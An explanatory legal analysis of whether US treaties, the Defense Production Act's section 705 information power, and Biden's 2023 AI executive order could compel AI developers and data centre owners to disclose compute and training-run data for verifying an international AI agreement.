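# US legal authority to compel AI developers' disclosure for treaty verification

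## Why a treaty promise does not by itself bind a private AI company

States that sign arms control treaties usually want to verify, by agreed means, that the other parties are doing what they promised. Verification normally starts with declarations, which are formal statements of facts that the treaty requires each state to submit, such as how many missiles it has and at which bases. The declarations are then checked through inspections and satellite images.

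Proposals for a treaty on advanced artificial intelligence borrow the use of declarations from missile treaties, but private companies hold much of the information the United States would have to declare. The government owns its missiles and knows where they are, whereas American companies train their own AI models, mostly in data centres the government does not own. The companies know how many chips they have, what they ran on them and how the models scored in tests. To give another country an account of American AI development, the government would first have to get this information from them. Some would volunteer it, but a declaration based on voluntary reports would leave out any company that declined, and a company with something to hide is the most likely to decline. The United States could therefore reliably keep its promise only if it had the legal power to make companies disclose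 the information.

Several American laws might supply the power to compel disclosure from AI developers. The Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute, lets the president demand information from industry, and President Biden used it in a 2023 executive order on AI that President Trump revoked in 2025. California and New York have their own transparency laws for AI developers. The Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998 is the closest model, because Congress passed it to make companies report information that a treaty required. It is an implementing statute, meaning an act of Congress that turns a treaty promise into duties binding people and companies inside the country. AI has no implementing statute because there is no AI treaty to implement.

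### What verifiers would ask for, and who has it

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) contains a full draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. States would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 arithmetic operations and would have to report any run above 10^22 to an international technical body before it starts. The report would include all the training code and data and an estimate of the total operations, and the body could ask for copies of the model saved during training. Each state would also have to register any cluster of networked chips with more capacity than 16 Nvidia H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025). The first register would be due within 120 days, and states would update it at least every 90 days.

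Most other proposals include similar measures. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight of them. Seven include a registry of chip locations, seven include on-site inspectors, five include reports on how owners use their computing power, and three would have a verifier re-run declared training work to check that the result matches. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, add test results, since one state may want proof that another state is using the same model it tested. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) adds the people who build and equip data centres, whose documents could reveal an undeclared site.

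| Kind of data | What the proposals ask for | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| Chip stocks | Location, type, number, serial numbers, connections between chips | Data centre owners, cloud companies |
| New chips | Records of production, sale, transfer and installation | Chip and memory makers, distributors |
| Training runs | Code, data, operations used, saved copies of the model | The company training the model; a cloud company may have the usage logs |
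| Test results | Scores, and proof that the right model took the test | The company training the model, outside testers |
| Sites | Entry for inspectors, cameras, building designs, power readings | Site operators, builders, equipment suppliers, utilities |

The right-hand column matters most for the law, because a frontier developer, meaning a company that trains the most capable AI models, holds only some of the items in the table. A statute that reached only frontier developers would miss the companies that rent them chips. A government cannot fill the gaps from public sources. Koopmanschap and Barten cite work by the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owns them but located the buildings for only 15% of the total, though it was looking only for large sites. Production records are easier to find but harder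 for Washington to demand, because TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all advanced logic chips, and of the three firms that make the memory these chips need, only Micron is American.

The technical literature has little on how a government would compel these disclosures. Koopmanschap and Barten deliberately set legal frictions aside. Scher and colleagues spend a few sentences on the question, pointing to the 1998 chemical weapons statute and Congress's changes to the Clean Air Act after the Montreal Protocol on ozone. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, expect that workable arrangements will need more engagement with public authorities and industry.

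### Medellín v. Texas

The Constitution's Supremacy Clause puts treaties beside federal statutes as "the supreme Law of the Land", and treaty obligations displace contrary state law, according to a note by the American Society of International Law. But American courts do not apply every treaty directly. A self-executing treaty becomes federal law on ratification. Courts will not enforce a non-self-executing treaty against private parties until Congress passes an implementing statute. The leading modern case on the difference is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Medellín v. Texas* (2008).

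José Ernesto Medellín was a Mexican national whom Texas had sentenced to death for murder. The police never told him that he could have his consulate notified, though the Vienna Convention on Consular Relations required them to. In 2004 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had breached the convention in the cases of 51 Mexicans, including Medellín, and owed each a review of conviction and sentence. President George W. Bush then declared in a memorandum that the country would comply by having state courts carry out the ruling. The Texas courts refused because Medellín had raised the claim too late under state law, and the Supreme Court sided with Texas, 6–3.

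In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), everyone agreed that the United States had an obligation under international law, but they disagreed about whether US courts had to enforce it. Under the United Nations Charter, each member "undertakes to comply" with the International Court of Justice's decisions. Chief Justice Roberts read those words as a promise that the political branches would act later. The Charter's only remedy for a breach is diplomatic, an appeal to the Security Council, which supported his reading. The majority wrote that a non-self-executing treaty "does not by itself give rise to domestically enforceable federal ...".

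In Medellín v. Texas, the justices disagreed about how much weight a treaty's wording should carry. Justice Breyer, writing for the three dissenters, thought the presence or absence of language about self-execution proved nothing, and would have weighed several factors case by case. Justice Stevens voted with the majority but rejected any presumption against self-execution. The wording of an AI treaty would probably still settle whether it binds a company directly. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues says "Each Party shall report" large training runs. "Shall" is firmer than the UN Charter's "undertakes", and the majority did note that the Charter provision lacked it. But the draft places the duty to report on the state. It mentions the company only as an "entity within its jurisdiction", and the clause doesn't name anyone for the company to report to or set a penalty if it fails to report.

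Negotiators could in principle write a self-executing AI treaty. The Supreme Court majority in Medellín v. Texas accepted that a president can negotiate language that plainly gives a treaty domestic force, and that two-thirds of the Senate can consent to it. Such a treaty would have to name the companies, the forms, the deadlines and the agency in charge, which is most of what a statute would contain. It would still need Congress to legislate criminal penalties and funding, since the usual view among American lawyers is that a treaty cannot by itself create a crime or spend public money.

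### Agreements made without Congress

Presidents make many international agreements without Senate approval. These executive agreements bind the country under international law, and some have changed legal rights at home. Bush's lawyers relied on a line of cases in which the Supreme Court had let presidents use executive agreements to settle American citizens' claims against foreign governments.

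The Court called those cases narrow. They rested on a practice more than 200 years old that Congress had known about and had not objected to. No comparable practice exists for ordering a company to open its records to a foreign state.

There is an argument on the other side. The Court used Justice Jackson's scheme from a 1952 case, in which presidential power is strongest when Congress has authorised the act, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when Congress has refused. It put Bush's memorandum in the weakest class, on the ground that senators who consent to a non-self-executing treaty have implicitly refused it domestic force. If the Senate never saw the agreement, it refused nothing, so a president might claim the uncertain middle ground. But what a president can do there depends largely on whether Congress has tolerated similar acts before, and it has had no occasion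 to tolerate this one. A firm that declined to answer would have a good defence, and a better one than under a ratified treaty in at least one respect: no legislator would have voted for any part of the bargain. (An agreement that Congress approves by statute is a different thing, because the approving statute can itself impose the duty.)

### From statute to executive order

The majority in *Medellín* said that presidents may still carry out a treaty "by some other means, so long as they are consistent with the Constitution". The most obvious means is an existing statute, and a president who uses one as Congress intended is at the strong end of Jackson's scale of presidential power. So the practical question is what existing statutes allow.

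The federal government normally imposes duties on a company in steps. Congress passes a statute, which can impose a duty directly or delegate authority by letting the president or an agency decide the details. To write a regulation, an agency normally publishes a proposed rule (a nonbinding draft), takes comments, and then issues a final rule, which has the force of law if it stays within what Congress delegated. An executive order ranks below statutes and regulations. It is an instruction from the president to federal officials, and it can burden a private company only if a statute or, rarely, the Constitution gives the president that power.

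Ranking these by how hard they are to undo gives roughly the same order. A new president can revoke a predecessor's executive order with a signature. A proposed rule is nearly as easy to undo, since the agency can simply drop it. An agency repealing a final rule must normally go through notice and comment again and give reasons that will survive in court, which can take a year or more. No president can repeal a statute, but where the statute only permits a demand for information, a president who dislikes the demand can stop making it.

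Treaties are not much more durable. One week after Bush's 2005 memorandum, Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice gave notice by letter that the United States was withdrawing from the protocol that had let the International Court of Justice hear the Mexican cases. Congress can also override a treaty. The U.S. Supreme Court noted in a footnote that a later federal statute supersedes inconsistent treaty provisions, even though the country may then be in breach of its international obligations.

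### What is in force in December 2026

The United States and China have so far announced nothing that would test any of this. After a summit in Washington in September 2026, the White House and the Chinese government each published a short text, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces both. The two sides set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI, and agreed to open a channel for reporting incidents. Neither text mentions company data. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) describe the summit as ending without a formal AI agreement in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*.

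In November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that Trump and Xi had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). A week later neither government had explained how that would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). Proposals to limit or track computing power are even less advanced, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) places them at "the conceptual or early negotiation stage".

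MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, want the US-China dialogue to remain a modest exchange of technical practice that does not lead to an arms-control-style bargain. But even a channel for incident warnings may run into the disclosure problem. Bessent has said that each side should be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving its models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Washington can warn Beijing only about incidents it has heard of, and the developer will usually hear first.

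### The sample agreement

In the absence of a real treaty, an imaginary one can serve as a yardstick. Call it the sample agreement. The United States and one other state promise to do the following:

- Twice a year, each declares every computing cluster on its territory above an agreed size and every training run above 10^26 operations.
- Each admits the other's inspectors for a few site visits a year.
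- All the data go to a joint commission of the two states, which keeps them confidential.

This is a mild agreement that bans nothing and does not require disclosure of code, training data or test results. Its threshold for training runs, 10^26 operations, is 10,000 times higher than the 10^22 reporting threshold in the draft by Scher and colleagues. They calculate that 16 H100 chips would take about a week to perform 10^22 operations. At the same rate, 100,000 of them would need about twelve days for 10^26, so only large companies would have such a run to declare.

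The size limit for clusters is the harder choice. Koopmanschap and Barten use an estimate that satellites can reliably spot a data centre above roughly 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 H100s. If the limit were set there, the other state could check much of the declaration by satellite. The lower the limit, the more the declaration depends on what companies tell their own government. Secrecy has a precedent in the 1991 START treaty on nuclear weapons, which came with a classified agreement on the coordinates of each side's sites.

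Whether a given American law could supply what the sample agreement needs comes down to five questions.

1. Whom does it reach? The agreement needs answers from data centre owners and cloud companies as well as frontier developers, including owners who have never trained a model.
2. What can it demand? A single reply to a single letter is not a report every six months, and a right to documents is not a right to walk into a building.
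3. Who may see the answers? Much of the material is confidential business information, whose release would harm the company that supplied it. A statute may let an agency collect it and forbid the agency to pass it on, and here it would go to a commission on which a foreign government sits.
4. What happens on refusal? The penalty might be prosecution, a fine or a court order, or there might be none.
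5. How long does it last? Some statutes carry a sunset clause, which ends their authority on a set date unless Congress extends it, while an executive order can vanish on a new president's first day. The sample agreement falls due every six months for as long as it stands.

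## The Defense Production Act's power to demand information

The Defense Production Act has outlasted Biden's 2023 order, so it is the obvious place to look for a power that could be used for treaty verification. However, most of the Act will expire on 11 December 2026 unless Congress extends it again.

### The three titles

Congress passed the Act in September 1950 to give the president some control over industrial production. Congress let four of the Act's seven original titles end in 1953, according to the notes to the U.S. Code's *Termination of chapter* section, leaving Titles I, III and VII.

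Title I lets the president make a company accept a federal contract and perform it ahead of its other work, as the Congressional Research Service explains in *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). Defence buyers use this power routinely. Title I also gives the president a stronger power to allocate materials, services and facilities. The government used it to ration aluminium and copper during the Korean War and to redirect vaccines and test kits in the pandemic. Otherwise the allocation power has had little use or testing in court, according to Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*.

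Title III lets the government lend to companies, guarantee their loans, subsidise them or promise to buy what they make. In October 2026 the Energy Department (2026) announced up to $150 million of Title III funding for American oil refineries. In 2025 the Defense Department used Title III to buy $400 million of preferred stock in the rare-earth miner MP Materials, though the statute doesn't explicitly authorise buying shares.

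Title VII contains most of the Act's remaining provisions, including the definitions, the sunset clause, a power to make voluntary agreements with industry, and section 705, the power to demand information. Many of the Act's powers depend on the phrase "national defense", which Title VII defines. The definition covers military and energy production, homeland security, stockpiling, space, military aid to foreign countries and the protection of critical infrastructure. It does not list arms control, though a government lawyer could try to argue that arms control is "directly related" to a listed activity.

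### What section 705 lets the president ask for

Section 705 of the Defense Production Act, titled *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel* in the U.S. Code, gives the president the power to demand information. The president can delegate this power to a department by executive order. President Trump did so in March 2020, when he gave the Act's pandemic powers to the secretaries of health and homeland security.

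The president may use section 705 on "any person", which in federal statutes ordinarily includes a company, regardless of its size or whether it has a government contract. A data centre owner that has never trained a model is therefore as subject to a demand as OpenAI, and so are the chip distributors and utilities that hold some of the information verifiers would want. Foreign firms are harder to compel. If a company defies a subpoena, the government has to seek enforcement from a federal court in a district where the company "is found or resides or transacts business", and a chipmaker with no American presence has no such district.

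The Act lets the government demand information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". A regulation suits a recurring duty, such as a report every six months, while a subpoena suits a demand to one company for a specific set of documents. "Or otherwise" allows less formal methods, such as a survey form or a letter from an official.

Under any of these methods, the president can require reports, take sworn testimony, inspect "premises or property" as well as books, and require companies to keep records. The record-keeping power matters for AI because a developer can't report how many operations a training run used if nobody logged them at the time. The inspection power belongs to the president and whoever acts for him. Section 705 does not mention outside parties, so a foreign inspector would need some other legal basis to enter an American data centre.

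A company can avoid producing documents away from the place where it usually keeps them by giving the government a certified copy or by entering into a stipulation, an agreed statement of what the documents contain. A stipulation might suit AI well, because a developer and an agency could agree on the size of a training run without anyone copying the logs.

### The limits on a demand

The main limit on section 705 is that the information must be "necessary or appropriate", in the president's discretion, to enforcing or administering the Act itself. The section therefore supports the Act's other powers. The connection to those powers is plain when the Commerce Department, before it places a priority order, asks how much steel a mill can roll, but not when the State Department wants a list of training runs because a treaty requires one.

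In 2003 Congress loosened the limit by letting the president collect information for studies of whether American industry can support the national defense. This provision would be the government's best argument for using section 705 to verify a treaty. Computing clusters are industrial capacity, the armed forces use AI, and a study of who owns the large clusters would resemble the studies Commerce already does. The argument is weaker for training runs, which are uses of capacity, but the size of a company's largest run is decent evidence of what it can do.

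A company would answer that the study was a pretext for a demand really made because of the treaty. Much would then depend on whether the government had its own use for the data. If the Defense Department used the survey to plan its purchases, the treaty would be a second use of lawfully collected information, and the dispute would shift to the confidentiality rule. If only the treaty partner read the survey, the company would have a much stronger case than the government.

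Section 705 requires the president to issue regulations ensuring that a competent official defines the scope and purpose of an inquiry before it starts. They must also ensure that no adequate and authoritative data are already available from "any Federal or other responsible agency". Because of the word "other", a developer that already files safety documents with a state agency might argue that the federal government should get them there. The argument would fail for anything the state doesn't collect, and probably for cluster sizes, but it could delay a declaration that has a deadline.

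Wilfully refusing a lawful demand is a crime, punishable under section 705 by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. Congress last raised the maximum fine in 1992, from $1,000, and it is trivial for a company that spends billions on chips. The prison term would worry its executives more. The government can also bring civil proceedings, asking a court to enforce a subpoena and to punish continued refusal as contempt. Under section 706, it can seek an order enforcing any provision of the Act, which would cover a company that ignored a survey or a reporting rule.

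### Passing the answers to a foreign government

Under section 705(d), a company can protect the information it hands over by requesting confidential treatment, without having to prove that release would harm it. Nobody may then publish or disclose the information unless the president determines that withholding it "is contrary to the interest of the national defense". An official who wilfully breaks this rule faces the same maximum fine and prison term as someone who refuses to answer.

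Giving the data to a joint commission with another state would be a disclosure in the ordinary sense, even if the commission kept everything secret. Section 705(d) forbids both publishing and disclosing information, and "disclosing" would add little if it meant the same as "publishing." This weakens any government argument that the rule is only about making information public. Declaring only anonymous totals would not help much either. The sample agreement covers each cluster and each large training run, and so few companies would have a run to declare that the other state could guess most of the names.

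The president would therefore have to use the exception, which requires a finding that keeping the information secret works against the national defense. A finding that disclosure would be harmless or good for diplomacy would not be enough. The president could reasonably argue that the other state will declare its clusters only if the United States declares its own, so secrecy would deprive the United States of the military advantage of knowing what a rival is training. The statute also leaves the determination to the president, and judges are reluctant to overrule a president on defense.

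Relying on the exception raises at least two difficulties. First, it refers to information the government has already obtained, so a standing order covering every future report would stretch its wording. A cautious government would make a fresh finding for each declaration. Second, the finding itself might be wrong. A list of the country's largest AI clusters and their locations would help a rival's military choose targets, and a developer would argue this in court.

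Even a valid finding would not protect the data after it was shared. The criminal penalty applies to American officials who leak, but American prosecutors could not practically reach a foreign official who took the data home, so companies would have to rely on whatever confidentiality terms the two governments had agreed. The next president could also decline to make the finding, which would leave the United States unable to send the declarations it held.

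### What the government normally uses it for

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security ordinarily uses section 705 to survey companies in a sector that matters to the armed forces. It conducts these surveys under Part 702 of title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations, and companies must respond. The bureau usually works with the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War.

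In November 2026 the two departments announced a survey of about 500 entities in additive manufacturing (3D printing), according to Newsroom America. They want to find out why qualifying 3D-printed parts for military use is so slow and expensive. A survey of large AI clusters would go to far fewer companies.

An industrial base survey only partly resembles a treaty declaration. In a survey, the government questions a sector once, for its own planning. The sample agreement requires answers to the same questions every six months, for a foreign reader. Section 705 allows the repetition, because the president may "require such reports" by regulation, but collecting them for a foreign reader would be new.

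### The Pentagon's threat to Anthropic

In February 2026 the Act came up in a different kind of dispute. Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon barred the use of its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. In January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had directed that AI contracts allow "any lawful use". On 24 February he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and threatened to invoke the Act unless the company accepted the Pentagon's terms by that Friday.

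Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, thought Hegseth was probably threatening to use Title I, and called that an enormous escalation from Biden's use of Title VII. Section 705, which is part of Title VII, only requires a company to give the government information about its business, while Title I lets the government decide what the company supplies, to whom and perhaps on what terms.

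That raises questions that a request for information does not, including whether the government can compel a company to provide something it doesn't normally sell. Commerce's regulations generally let a company reject a priority order for an item it does not supply. Anthropic could argue that it offered Claude without usage limits to nobody. The Pentagon could reply that it was the same model on different terms, and the allocation power does let the president set conditions. Rozenshtein thought the breadth of that language arguably favoured the government, but that its case would be weaker if it demanded that Anthropic retrain the model without its safeguards, which looks much more like ordering a new product. Forced retraining might also raise a free speech claim, and would face the major questions doctrine, under which courts are sceptical when officials claim vast powers from unclear statutes.

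A demand for the size of a training run does not require a developer to make a new product or change an existing one, so Anthropic's best arguments against Hegseth would be of little use against a treaty survey. If a court had upheld a Title I order against Anthropic, the ruling would also have done little to settle whether the government could show the company's records to a foreign state.

James Baker, a former chief judge of the military appeals court whom Rozenshtein cites, has observed that having a power available can be enough to get a result by consultation. The same may be true of section 705 for treaty verification. A company that knows the government could compel a report may prefer to negotiate its form and supply it voluntarily, though the government would lose this leverage if the Act lapsed.

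### The expiry date

Congress has renewed the Act's temporary provisions at least 53 times since 1950, according to the Congressional Research Service. The shortest renewal, in October 1990, was for five days. Congress let the Act lapse later that month and didn't restore it until August 1991, when it backdated the renewal to cover the gap.

The Act's legal status has been unstable again since 2025. A 2018 renewal expired on 30 September 2025, and the Act lapsed until November, when Congress revived it until 30 January 2026. Congress then extended it to 30 September 2026, and later to 11 December through a stopgap funding law. The latest extension is a single sentence in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026). The stopgap passed the Senate by 90 votes to 6 and the House by 370 to 48, and became law on 2 September, as GovCon Wire reported in *New CR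 Blocks New Defense Production Starts* (2026).

Lawmakers had not agreed on a replacement by early December. On 2 December Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, said there was still time for a funding deal (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026, *With Nine Days Until Deadline, Jeffries Says Shutdown Can Be Avoided*). The most likely outcome was another stopgap, lasting until February or March (Trapnell, 2026, *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*). A stopgap would renew the Act only if Congress wrote in a new date, as it did in September.

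In July the House voted 216 to 212 to pass its annual defence bill (Defense Daily, *House Narrowly Votes To Pass $1.15 Trillion FY ‘27 NDAA*). The bill includes an amendment that would extend the Act through 2031, but it has stalled in the Senate (Breaking Defense, *House passes 2027 NDAA while measure remains stalled in the Senate*, 2026).

### Does section 705 survive a lapse?

Section 705 is subject to the Act's sunset. Four other sections have no expiry date. Section 104 limits some presidential actions that Congress has not authorised. Section 707, exempted in 2003, shields companies that obey an order which later turns out to be invalid. Section 708, exempted in 1971, covers voluntary agreements with industry, and section 721, exempted in 1991, covers government review of foreign takeovers.

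Yet section 705 itself gives the president the information power while the Act "is in effect and for a period of two years thereafter". Read alone, that wording would keep it in force through any lapse of less than two years, including the one in 2025.

The two provisions are hard to reconcile. The government could argue that the two-year phrase must have some effect, and that it would have none if section 705 expired with the rest of the Act. A company could reply that Congress rewrote the sunset clause in 2009, decades after it enacted the two-year phrase, and left section 705 off the list of provisions that survive. Both arguments are plausible, and a company that received a demand during a lapse would have good reason to challenge it.

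Winning that argument might not help the government much, because the information must still serve the administration of the Act, and much less of the Act is left to administer once Titles I and III have ended. Checking whether a company had carried out an old contract would qualify. Requiring a new round of training-run declarations probably would not, unless the government could present it as an industry study. Section 706 does preserve prosecutions for refusals that took place before a lapse. If Congress later backdated a renewal, as it did in 1991, it still couldn't criminalize a refusal that was lawful at the time, because the Constitution forbids retroactive criminal laws.

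### The DPA Modernization Act of 2026

The U.S. House's *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (H.R. 7688) is the most detailed proposal for changing the DPA's power to demand information. Its sponsors introduced it on 25 February, the day after Hegseth's meeting with Amodei, and the House Financial Services Committee approved it 41–0 in April. By August the Senate had no companion bill. The text of H.R. 7688 makes only small changes to the wording of section 705.

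| | Now | Under H.R. 7688 |
|---|---|---|
| Link to the Act | "Necessary or appropriate", in the president's discretion | "Necessary" |
| Industry studies | Information obtained "in order" to perform them | Information "essential" to perform them |
| Maximum fine for refusing, or for leaking | $10,000 | $100,000 |
| Sensitive personal information | No specific bar | The president may not use section 705 to get it |
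| Where to challenge a demand | Usually a federal district court | Only the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
| Expiry | 11 December 2026 | 30 September 2031 |

The first row matters most for a treaty. At present, a company that thinks a demand is irrelevant to the Act has to contest the president's discretion. If Congress deleted the phrase granting that discretion, a judge could ask more directly whether the government needs the information to run the Act, and needing it for a treaty would be a weak justification. The bill would also limit Title I orders to declared emergencies and disasters, so the government would less often need information to administer Title I.

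Another part of the bill, however, would set up a subcommittee on emerging technology to study how fields including AI and semiconductors affect activities essential to the national defense. This would make a survey of AI capacity easier to defend as part of the Act's administration. The bar on sensitive personal information would probably not affect a declaration of clusters and operations. But it could restrict requests about the people who build and equip data centres, and some verification proposals involve tracing those people.

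The bill would not change the confidentiality exception apart from the higher fine. A company that objected to a presidential finding under that exception would have to go directly to the appeals court in Washington.

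## The 2023 executive order's reporting duty and its revocation

The United States has come closest to collecting treaty-style data on AI in 2024, when the Biden administration used section 705 to question developers about their training runs and computing clusters. It did so for domestic reasons, and no foreign government was due to receive the answers. The arrangement lasted less than fifteen months from the order to its revocation.

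### What section 4.2 required

President Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* on 30 October 2023. Most of it gave federal agencies work to do, such as writing guidelines and assessing risks. Section 4.2 gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring information from companies under the Defense Production Act.

The first group of companies were those developing a "dual-use foundation model" or showing an intent to develop one. Biden's definition covered large general-purpose models that were good at dangerous tasks, such as helping a non-expert make a chemical weapon, or could easily be modified to be. Safeguards against misuse did not exempt a model. Until Commerce set its own test, a threshold of training compute (the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model) determined which models counted. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *The AI Executive Order* cited a press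 report that officials had set the threshold to exclude every existing model and include the next generation.

These developers had to report on three subjects. One was training, including runs they had only planned, and how they protected it from sabotage or intrusion. Another was model weights, the numbers inside a trained model that determine its outputs. Developers had to report who owned and held the weights and how they guarded them, since anyone who steals the weights can run the model.

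The third subject was red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Until the National Institute of Standards and Technology issued guidance on these tests, developers had to report the results of any they had already run for dangers involving biological weapons, hacking, the use of software to influence real or virtual events, and models that copy themselves.

Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster had a separate duty to report its existence, location and computing power, whether or not they had ever trained a model. The cluster declaration in the sample agreement covers almost exactly the same information. The duty to report planned training would cover much of the other half of the agreement's declarations.

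Biden addressed all this to the Secretary, who "shall require" the reports. A company therefore had nothing to answer until Commerce asked.

### The survey of January 2024

On 26 January 2024, two days before its deadline, Commerce sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop the models in question (Federal Register, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*, 2024). Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo told an audience at Stanford that companies would have to report "every time they train a new large language model" and share the safety data (*AI Tech Giants Will Have to Report Training and Safety Tests*).

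Commerce never named the recipients of its survey. Bloomberg Law, in *Biden's AI Order Taps Cold War Crisis Powers for Tech Oversight* (2023), expected OpenAI, Microsoft and Google to be among those reporting. The Federal Register notice mentions only developers, but Rozman-Kendler (2024), in *Statement of Thea D. Rozman-Kendler*, told a House subcommittee that the survey covered "frontier Artificial Intelligence (AI) developers and computing cluster providers". The difference would matter to a verifier because, if Commerce wrote only to developers, companies that own large clusters and rent them out may never have received a survey, although Biden's order plainly covered them.

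The best public evidence that the survey worked is a sentence in the Department of Commerce's *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* (2024). According to that sentence, companies had reported their red-team results, their plans to train powerful models, and which of their own clusters were large enough to train them. This covers most of what Biden had asked for and suggests that the cluster reports came from developers.

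The department did not disclose which companies had answered or how many. In September 2024 its Bureau of Industry and Security called the exercise a "pilot survey" when it proposed a permanent rule (Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024)). Under the draft, companies that had submitted "complete information" would not have to repeat it, which leaves open whether some answers were incomplete. There is no public account of whether any company refused or officials checked the answers against other evidence. Section 705 would have allowed officials to inspect premises and records, but Biden asked only for reports in section 4.2.

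In November 2023 the Americans for Prosperity Foundation, a free-market group, asked Commerce for records showing the department's authority to demand the reports. Commerce staff acknowledged the request the next day and warned that they would miss the statutory 20-day deadline (Department of Commerce 2023). The foundation sued in January 2024 (Americans for Prosperity Foundation, *Complaint*, 2024). The suit sought documents and did not ask the court to stop the reporting. The foundation could not have obtained the companies' answers in any case, because Commerce treated them as confidential under section 705(d), which would also bar sharing them with a treaty partner without a presidential finding.

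### The government's case

Officials had to show that the survey served the Act's purpose, national defense. They explained their reasoning at length only in the September 2024 Federal Register notice, eight months after the survey went out. They first argued that defense suppliers, including makers of aircraft, tanks, missile launchers, surveillance satellites and cybersecurity software, already used AI to improve their products. More capable models would improve these products further, so the government had to be ready to make sure that suppliers could get them. To do that, it needed to know how many American companies were building such models or had the hardware to build them.

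The officials used the same reasoning for the safety questions. The armed forces can't rely on a product containing a model that behaves unpredictably or that an enemy can disable, so the government needed test results and cybersecurity details. It also needed to know which dangerous abilities developers had found in their models, so that defence suppliers could prepare for an adversary with the same abilities.

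The argument fits section 705's provision for studies of industrial capacity, which Commerce had long conducted. Rozman-Kendler counted more than 60 assessments and 150 surveys over 38 years, on subjects including clothing and footwear. Given that record, a survey of AI companies does not look like a novel use of the power.

Some of those surveys, though, had more specific backing from Congress than the AI reporting duty did. A 2021 defence statute told Commerce to use the Act to survey the microelectronics industry, but Congress had passed nothing similar for AI models. Supporters sometimes treated that gap as a reason for the president to act. The Washington Times (2024) reported that Representative Gerry Connolly, a Virginia Democrat, defended Biden on the ground that "this is not a serious Congress" and would not legislate soon. That is a political defence, and courts do not treat a failure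 to legislate as a grant of power.

### The critics' case

Republicans in Congress and several free-market groups argued that Biden had turned a production law into an oversight law. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, told a House committee in March 2024 that the government would be watching a whole industry for risks unrelated to production. At the same hearing, Representative Nancy Mace called the use of the Act "quite frankly illegal". She also complained that the new powers had "no logical sunset", but section 705 was then due to expire in September 2025.

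Ashley Mehra, then a Yale law student, made the argument in most detail in *Executive Orders on AI* (2025), written for the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre at George Mason University. She conceded that the wording of section 705 is broad enough to give a president significant discretion over AI reporting. But the information must serve the administration of the Act, and she read the Act as a means of securing scarce goods for defence. She argued that AI was not scarce, since the market had taken in more than $214 billion in the year after the order. She thought the reports were really meant to help officials design future regulation.

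Mehra's evidence about Biden's motives is weaker than her reading of the statute. To show that the reporting duty served general social aims, she quoted passages on ethics, labelling and discrimination, but all of them come from the order's opening sections on purpose and principles. In section 4.2, which created the duty, Biden said the aim was to ensure the "continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI", including for national defense. Her point about scarcity is also hard to reconcile with the Commerce Department's past surveys of industries, which it conducted without waiting for a shortage.

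Officials' own remarks give Mehra's argument more support. Rozman-Kendler testified that the answers would help the government write safety and security standards for frontier models, which is close to what Mehra suspected. In December 2023 Saif Khan of the Commerce Department assured House Republicans that the reporting was "really just an information gathering exercise", Axios reported, in answer to Representative Cathy McMorris Rodgers, who feared a "permission based approval process". Yet when the reporting began, Biden's AI adviser Ben Buchanan said that the government wanted to know that systems were safe before release and that "companies need to meet that bar" (Boak (2024), in *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*). Section 4.2 did not let Commerce block a model, but a company's lawyer could still have used Buchanan's words to argue that the survey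 was a first step towards licensing.

The National Taxpayers Union called the reporting duty "backdoor licensing". Its paper *Recent Defense Production Act Use on AI & Drug Manufacturing* also argued that AI had little provable connection to defence, and noted that a $5 million prize for a model as good as a Mathematical Olympiad gold medallist was still unclaimed. Later events have weakened that argument. In February 2026 the defense secretary threatened to use the Defense Production Act to get Claude on his own terms, and by July two Chinese companies' systems had achieved perfect Olympiad scores, according to AFP.

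### What no court decided

Most of these questions have not been settled since 2023. No company is known to have challenged the survey in court, and critics who had not received it would have struggled to show the personal injury that federal courts require to hear a case. Judges therefore never decided whether a commercial AI developer with no defence contract belongs to the "industrial base" that Commerce may study, or whether safety test results count as information about industrial capability.

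Mehra expected a court to apply the test in *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich*, a case about an order President Clinton issued under a federal procurement statute. The judges there looked for a clear "nexus", or connection, between the order and the statute's purposes. She also thought a court might invoke the major questions doctrine because of the cost to companies, for which she had no figures, and the number of AI bills in state legislatures. The doctrine seems a poor fit for a questionnaire, but it would fit better if the government had made the answers a condition of releasing a model.

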